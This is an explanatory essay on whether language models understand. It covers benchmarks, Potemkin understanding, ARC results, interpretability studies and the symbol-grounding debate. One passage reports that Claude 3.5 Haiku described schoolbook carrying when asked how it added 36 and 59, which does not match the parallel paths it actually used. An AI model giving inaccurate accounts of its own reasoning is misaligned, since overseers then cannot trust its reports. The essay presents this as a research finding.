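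A wrong answer can also mislead, as when a good student panics in an exam. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as what "ijkl" changes to if "abcd" changes to "abce". Nearly everyone answers "ijkm", and the models did too. With a rearranged alphabet, people still did well but the models usually failed. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reports that Mitchell took these failures as a sign that the models lacked understanding. She sees the core of understanding as reliably "doing the right thing in a new situation".

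Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu disagreed in 2024. Finding the next letter in a rearranged alphabet takes careful counting, which GPT-4 did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run a program to count, it solved about as many puzzles as people did. Removing an obstacle and seeing performance recover is much better evidence of hidden competence than only suspecting that an obstacle exists.

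### Physics students and zips

People can also get right answers without much understanding. A student can pass a physics course by learning which formula goes with which type of problem. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about 30 questions on everyday motion, none of which require calculation. The wrong options are beliefs common among students. In one question, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car. Under Newton's third law, the two push on each other equally hard, but many students who can recite the law choose the option in which the truck pushes harder.

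Richard Hake (1998) collected the results of more than 6,000 students in 62 courses, who had taken this test or a closely related one at the start and end of their course. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class had made:

gain = (final score − starting score) ÷ (100 − starting score)

In courses with ordinary lectures, the average gain was 0.23, so a class that started at 45% would have finished at about 58%. The average was 0.48 in courses where students spent class time working on problems and discussing them. At Harvard, Eric Mazur gave his students an exam with a standard circuit calculation and a question about which light bulbs would get brighter when a switch closed. Many of them could do the calculation but could not answer the question about the bulbs.

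People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them work and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was smaller or absent for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities, film plots and how to bake biscuits. It was largest for devices with many visible parts, perhaps because people mistake being able to see how something works for being able to explain it.

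### Defining a concept and misusing it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) suggests that exams are still useful for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A haiku, for example, has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to catch it.

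Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she interprets a concept correctly in every case. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, it can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

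To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly in three tasks:

- deciding whether something is an example of the concept
- producing an example that meets certain conditions
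- editing a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1.

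*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues doubled one of their rates, though the post also halves the other two, which they had not doubled. Its more serious objections are that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that nobody gave people the same tasks. Results from the Force Concept Inventory support the first objection. They show that people can recite Newton's third law without understanding it, so reciting the law is not a keystone even for humans.

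Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this with a harder keystone, which also requires a model to classify several examples correctly before it counts as having passed. This only modestly improved how well passing predicted success on further examples. They also describe mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These are persuasive individually, but they don't show how often people would fail.

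In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent with what it had produced about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. A misunderstanding like the eight-syllable line would make a model consistently wrong, so it doesn't explain GPT-4o's inconsistency.

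All these models are old now. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a larger set of self-agreement tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own question. Agreement varied widely between models and tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 at recognising valid examples they had produced, but 0.60 at endorsing lists of examples they had written.

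Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier AI answers. They compared only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which medical concepts it got wrong. Still, the result fits the haiku example, where someone with a stable misunderstanding is perfectly self-consistent. Self-consistency is therefore at most a necessary condition for understanding.

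### Coloured grids

A good way to reduce the influence of memory is to set puzzles with rules that nobody has seen before. François Chollet published a set of these in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, these puzzles are static. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

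The best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of a private set of these puzzles. Soon afterwards, a version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a similar set at its highest effort. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set. By September 2026, leading models were scoring close to the maximum on the original test.

Researchers have used ConceptARC to test whether high scores came from the intended ideas. Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues introduced it in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Its simpler puzzles are built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as give the answer.

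In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary codes the researchers had used to turn pictures into text.

Given the puzzles as text, o3 got 76% right and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. The 7% is uncertain, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People saw the puzzles as pictures, and they might also have used odd numerical rules if they had seen only numbers.

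When o3 got the puzzles as pictures, its score fell to 29%, even though it could run programs to analyse the images. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often found the right rule but drew the grid wrongly, so the score underestimated its competence with pictures, after overestimating it in the other format.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, extended the Potemkin idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each ARC puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

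1. Write a program that carries it out.
2. Judge which of five pairs of grids follow it.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On the ordinary version, the three strongest models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but each of the five models passed only 21% to 58% of them in all five ways. On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the figure was 1% to 8%.

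These numbers look worse than they are, because a solver had to meet all five requirements. One with an independent 90% chance of meeting each would meet all five only 59% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so 3% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and the only human check was that somebody on the team could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. The better evidence is that models often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program. A person with the program in front of her would be unlikely to do this, but the models did each task in a separate conversation and so did not have the program in front of them.

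Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a model could not get full marks by luck. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tried, solved 63% of all the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. With a 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. So it had evidently worked out some rules properly, but for many others it had a method that worked only some of the time. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

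### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested those models and others, 18 in all, on questions that most people find easy. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model tried every question several times, and the strictest score counts a family as solved only if four tries at each of its four questions, 16 answers in all, are correct.

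| Model | One try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The top five models averaged about 97% on a single try and 86% on the strict score. If their mistakes had been independent, the strict score would have been about 60%, so the mistakes must cluster. When a model failed, it was usually on only one of the four questions, and it got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

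Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. Longer reasoning did little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the change the researchers had made.

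The exam is a harsher test of models than its name suggests. It includes only questions that at least one model had failed, and then only families whose original question at least three of four people had solved. Even after this selection, people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is lower than the leading models' scores on the whole exam. Nobody measured how often people would get 16 in a row.

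People also sometimes answer a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. People and the models differed most in which questions were hard for them. People did worst on logic and mathematics and best on vision, while the models did the reverse.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The same models, or close relatives of them, now solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version of it. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and it matters to mathematicians because those places determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Kelly and colleagues cite the proof and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for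 flowing fluids, to show how far the models' best work is from their worst.

The usual reasons for doubting that a right answer shows understanding hardly apply here. Claude had no existing proof to copy, and shallow cues cannot get an invalid proof past a computer that checks every step. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so one can still ask how much of the performance was Claude's. But it is hard to see how anything could contribute to such a proof without some kind of competence in number theory.

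Many mathematicians object to treating such results as the point of their subject. In September 2026, two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

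This view predates the dispute. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce "human understanding". In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) likewise calls human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. In the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the 25, had already urged mathematicians to keep sight of goals broader than those computers can efficiently resolve.

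Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of new understanding because people could seldom solve one without it. In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, it worked as a keystone. The link had already weakened in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians complained that they now knew the theorem was true but not why. Mathematicians can study an AI's proof and learn from it, but they no longer need to understand why a theorem is true before it can be proved.

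The medallists' argument is about what people understand, so it doesn't imply that Claude understands nothing about prime numbers. Similarly, a student's failure to follow a lecture is no evidence that the lecturer doesn't understand the subject.

### How even an ability has to be

On an ability-based account, a model can understand number theory and still be bad at interpreting pictures. People's understanding varies by subject too. Some very capable people cannot recognise their friends' faces, but they still know what a friend is.

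The account is harder to apply to a model that counts the mugs correctly in three pictures and miscounts them in the fourth. Most people would fail if they had to be right every time, but requiring only one right answer is far too lenient. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because in nearly every family they got at least one of the 16 answers right. But someone guessing among four options would do that 99% of the time. Any reasonable threshold lies somewhere between one right answer and all of them, and the account does not specify one. The threshold could depend on what is at stake, so that a model might count as understanding dosages well enough to pass an exam but not well enough to prescribe.

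Defenders of the account also need a way to decide which failures to excuse. We are confident that a pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play because we know what a broken arm does. We know much less about what interferes with a language model's performance. If o3 fails a puzzle as a picture and solves it as text, the picture format might be hiding an ability it has, or the text might contain the kind of cue that helped Clever Hans. Excusing every failure would make it impossible to refute the claim that a model has an ability. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's approach is a reasonable test. A failure doesn't count against the ability if the model succeeds once a specific obstacle is removed, provided that removing the obstacle does not also give away the answer.

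People's abilities usually go together. Someone who can prove theorems can almost always count mugs, though the physics students show that the links between abilities can be weaker than teachers hope. Language models combine abilities differently, so each ability needs its own test. On a model-based account, human abilities go together because many of them depend on the same inner model, which raises the question of whether a language model has anything similar.

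## Looking for understanding inside a network

Researchers can look for an inner model in a network directly, because a computer can record every activation while the network runs, whereas a brain scanner picks up only a blurred fraction of what nerve cells do. The hard part is working out what the activations represent, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. Much of the field's best evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task, where researchers know in advance what the right inner model would look like.

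### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, written as lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C5". Nothing in the data described the board, the colours or the rules. The network's first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not just memorised games, because when the researchers left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

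The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts yes if the total is above zero. Suppose a layer has two units, and a probe for whether there is a black disc on E5 has weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of −2. Activations of 2 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, so the probe predicts yes. Activations of 0 and 2 give −4, so it predicts no.

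Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, but probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. A more powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers tried the same probes on a network with random weights. The error stayed at about 26%, which means the original network had learned to represent the board during training.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that linear probes work after all. The earlier probes had been trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but the network encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

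A network could represent a board without using it, just as language models mapped the grid of words but could not apply it. So Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. If the network relied on its board, it should predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. The intervention worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, which the training data cannot have contained.

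This is strong evidence that the network uses an inner model, at least for a closed world of 64 squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found hints that the network uses other methods near the end of a game, when there are few moves to choose from.

### From memorising to a method

On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do it on a clock of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and kept the rest for testing.

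The network soon got all the training sums right and most of the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel.

When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle. For 55 + 71, the method goes as follows:

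1. Turn each number into an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle. One step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the circle.
3. Combine the two points using rules from school trigonometry: cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, and sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b. The result is the point at 401.4 degrees, which is the same as the point at 41.4 degrees. The circle has taken care of subtracting 113.
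4. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The number 13 is at 41.4 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
5. Do the same on several circles where each step covers a larger angle, and add the scores.

The last step is necessary because, on the first circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as high. On a circle that turns ten times faster, the neighbours score lower, but some more distant numbers score nearly 1. Adding the two scores separates the right answer from both:

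| Answer | Slow circle | Circle ten times faster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 1.848 |
| 24 | 0.819 | 0.986 | 1.805 |

The actual network used five circles, which widened the gap further.

To see when this method appeared, Nanda, Chan and colleagues switched off the parts of the network that carried it out, and then everything else, at many points during training. The network first memorised the sums. It then built the general method, but its test score stayed poor because the memorised answers outweighed the method. The score jumped only when training removed those answers, so the change was much more gradual than the test scores suggested. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives the same account of the timing. The change also depended on a training penalty for large weights, which is smaller for one compact method than for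 thousands of stored answers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks trained with different settings can learn different methods for the same problem. Some apparent differences come from the researchers' tools, though. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use a messier method, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition. On a clock of seven numbers, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so 6 × 4 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁷. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, which is 3.

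A model-based account gives good reason to say that the addition network understands addition on a clock of 113, because the network contains a compact procedure that captures how the sums work. But the network would do badly on Woodward's what-if question. The number 113 is fixed in its weights, so it could not compute 55 + 71 on a clock of 114.

### A good map and a lost driver

Networks can also perform very well with a poor inner model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NE, E". The training data did not include the street map, which had 4,580 intersections. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

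The researchers then simulated detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so a 1% chance per turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them. The network therefore seems to have failed on almost every route with even one detour.

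A larger network, trained on random walks through the streets, did much better, producing valid routes 97% of the time even when half its turns were random. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that this network, too, was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion after looking inside the larger network. They could read the current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to "move" the taxi to a place next to its destination, the network chose the turn that led from the new place to the destination in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used random intersections for the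 edit. They also found a set of activations that encoded the direction of the destination.

On this account, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of where it is. It has to represent thousands of intersections with far fewer independent directions in its activations, so the codes for different intersections overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. Strengthening the correct signal after every turn raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harsh detour test, it raised the success rate only from 63% to 72%, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

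Vafa and colleagues were right about the network trained on shortest routes, which had a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of its intersections. No one could have told from the success rates on ordinary routes alone which network had the better map.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' orbits has discovered gravity. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small amount of data giving the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and star's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already used something like this law should need only a few examples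 to predict the force.

The model's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions, they got a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

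The results were similar for Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks further on new questions about the board, the networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Training a network to predict the next move encourages it to track which moves a board allows, but not necessarily anything more about the board.

They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them. The models mostly predicted the other forces badly. This is weak evidence, since the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt called the forces "outcomes" without explaining them.

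In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to how the data was presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and an untrained network treats neighbouring tokens as no more related than "dog" and "boil". Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable.

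A network that saw the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse in Kepler's laws almost perfectly and the force less well, while a network that saw only the last two positions did the reverse. The network that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because noise in a few positions hardly affects an ellipse fitted to many.

Training a network only to predict may not favor the deeper of two theories, since Kepler's laws are enough to predict where the planet will be next. Liu and colleagues knew which theory they wanted and chose the network's input to suit it. Nobody could have done this for Newton, because his theory did not yet exist. Their evidence also comes from probes, without interventions like those in the Othello study, so it does not show that the second network uses the force it encodes.

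### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how groups of activations influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When the model added 36 and 59, several paths ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and a third computed that its last two digits were 95. The paths reinforced one another at 95, much as the circles did in the small network.

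When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the schoolbook method: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This accurately describes how people add on paper, and the model had presumably learned it from text that people wrote. The paths that do the adding formed separately, as training corrected the weights, and nothing required the model's explanations to match them.

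People's explanations often fail in a similar way. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to skip the adding and subtracting before they could report doing so, answering too quickly to have done the calculation but saying that they had. Adults' explanations can be wrong too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most people missed the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning details that only the rejected face had.

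A person who has just carried a 1 while adding on paper can report that step accurately because she had it in mind. A language model that writes out its working before answering is somewhat better placed to explain its answer than one that answers immediately, because it can use what it has written. But a model's explanation of an immediate answer, like a person's explanation of why she likes a face, is poor evidence of the process that produced it.

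### Three tiers and a motley mix

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding in a language model. Each tier involves grasping a different kind of connection and builds on the one before.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. When they set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model wrote, just as the Othello network's representation of the board affected its output.

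State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as that Michael Jordan was a basketball player, and the network can store them in its weights. Others change, such as the positions of the discs on an Othello board, and the network has to update them as it processes its input.

Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that replaced its memorised sums with rotations around a circle.

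They nevertheless think that the result differs from human understanding, because a language model solves most problems with what they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 used one path that raised the probability of every sport and another, triggered by his name, that favoured basketball. Good and bad methods operate side by side, and little ensures that the good ones determine the answer. Some models contain a mechanism that correctly follows the logic of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound can override it.

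Memorisation and reasoning can be partly separated inside a network. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the weights in a language model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then recited memorised text much less well, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but they argue that people, unlike models, can notice and override a shortcut and want to explain as much as possible with a few principles. They conclude that a model's long record of right answers does not justify the trust that a person's would, since we cannot tell from the answers which mechanisms produced them.

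The contrast is real but seems too sharp. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments whose conclusions they found believable, but only 56% of valid ones whose conclusions they found unbelievable. Plausibility outweighed logic there too. Many people also never look for a deeper principle once they have a method that works, like the physics students who memorised formulas.

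Machines can also search for a few principles. A penalty on large weights was enough to push a tiny network towards such a principle, and GPT-6 Astra worked out written rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Beckmann and Queloz's description fits best when a model answers at once, as Claude did with 36 + 59. It fits less well when a model writes out its reasoning and checks it, though the mixture of mechanisms still produces every token.

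## Whether understanding needs contact with the world or conscious experience

The Othello network keeps track of a board it has never seen. A sceptic could accept this and still say that its activations share the board's structure without being about the board. The same worry applies to what a language model learns from text. It may place "tiger" close to "lion" and far from "teapot", but these are relations between words, and they may not make "tiger" refer to the animal.

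Stevan Harnad named this worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) and gave its best-known illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up is defined only by other words she can't read. Harnad thought this would be difficult but perhaps possible if Chinese were her second language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible if Chinese were her first language, and he compared AI programs that only manipulate symbols to this first-language learner.

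Harnad's solution was to connect some words to the senses. A child learns to pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything else she sees, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has them. She does the same for stripes. If someone then tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his target was therefore narrower than that of Searle's Chinese Room argument, which was also aimed at neural networks.

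Most words don't need a direct connection to the world. If a dictionary defines a foal as a young horse and a horse as a grown foal, the definitions are circular, but a reader who can already recognise horses and knows "young" can still learn "foal". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of such links to find how few words a reader would have to know already. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and others estimated that about 1% of a dictionary's words, if well chosen, are enough to define all the rest. On Harnad's account, a learner needs some contact with the world, but very little.

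### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They call the sounds, marks or bytes of a language its form. Meaning, for them, is the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which normally concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind. To understand the words is to work out that intention. Their thought experiment goes as follows:

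1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable.
2. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent.
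4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that someone meant it.
5. A bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much data it gets. They define meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent, and the system's data contains only form.

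Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, and they have been trained on far more text than the octopus saw, including accounts of what bears do and what people can make from sticks. So the prediction that its answers would eventually expose such a system has held up poorly. Their definition of meaning is unaffected, because if meaning is a relation to something outside the text, good answers alone cannot show that a model has it. Bender and Koller also restrict their claim to systems that learn only by predicting strings. Most leading models now learn from images and rewards as well, so the claim does not cover them.

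Text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. In another of their examples, a model learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub without seeing any program's output. But real programs often include comments and tests that state what the output should be. Ordinary text likewise records what happened when people dropped glasses and met bears. A network that saw only lists of directions learned a usable map of Manhattan's intersections. However, the directions alone don't make this a map of Manhattan rather than of another city with the same layout, and more text doesn't obviously solve this part of the grounding problem.

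### What could connect a model's words to things

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although none exist, and no one learns "justice" by looking at it. If understanding such words means grasping their connections to other concepts, a model could do that from text. The reply is persuasive for abstract words like "justice" but less so for words for physical objects, like "coconut". It also doesn't solve the Manhattan problem, because two cities with the same layout have all the same internal relations.

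Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's connection to other people's use of words may be enough for its own words to refer to things in the world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. Putnam also described an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The track isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A language model does have an indirect connection, since its use of "Churchill" comes from how people who knew or read about him used the name.

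Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a language model's words can refer depends on whether the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it lacks the necessary intentions, and Fenoglio would say that it takes on none of a speaker's commitments. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument doesn't show that the model understands its words, because people can refer to things they know hardly anything about, as Putnam could with elms.

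In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose that training can connect a model's inner states to the world. They draw on a theory that explains what an inner state represents by what it is for. A heart, for example, is for pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for that effect. Suppose people reward a model when it correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and penalise it when it says Sydney. Training then preserves the inner states that lead to true answers because those answers are true. On this theory, those states now have the function of tracking a fact about Australia, although the model has never been there.

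One objection is that people reward answers that seem true to them, so the states' function might be to please raters. This objection is weaker when a computer checks a proof or runs a program, because the reward then doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The reply also covers only states that feedback has shaped, and it depends on a disputed theory of representation. Harnad remains unconvinced. In *Language writ large*, a 2025 dialogue with ChatGPT, he says that language models completely lack the sensory and bodily grounding that connects people's words to things, and he looks for the source of their abilities in properties of language at a very large scale.

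*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that researchers can make progress without settling which theory of meaning is right, by comparing the concepts of learners with and without grounding. If grounding matters, those concepts should differ measurably.

### What blind people know about colour

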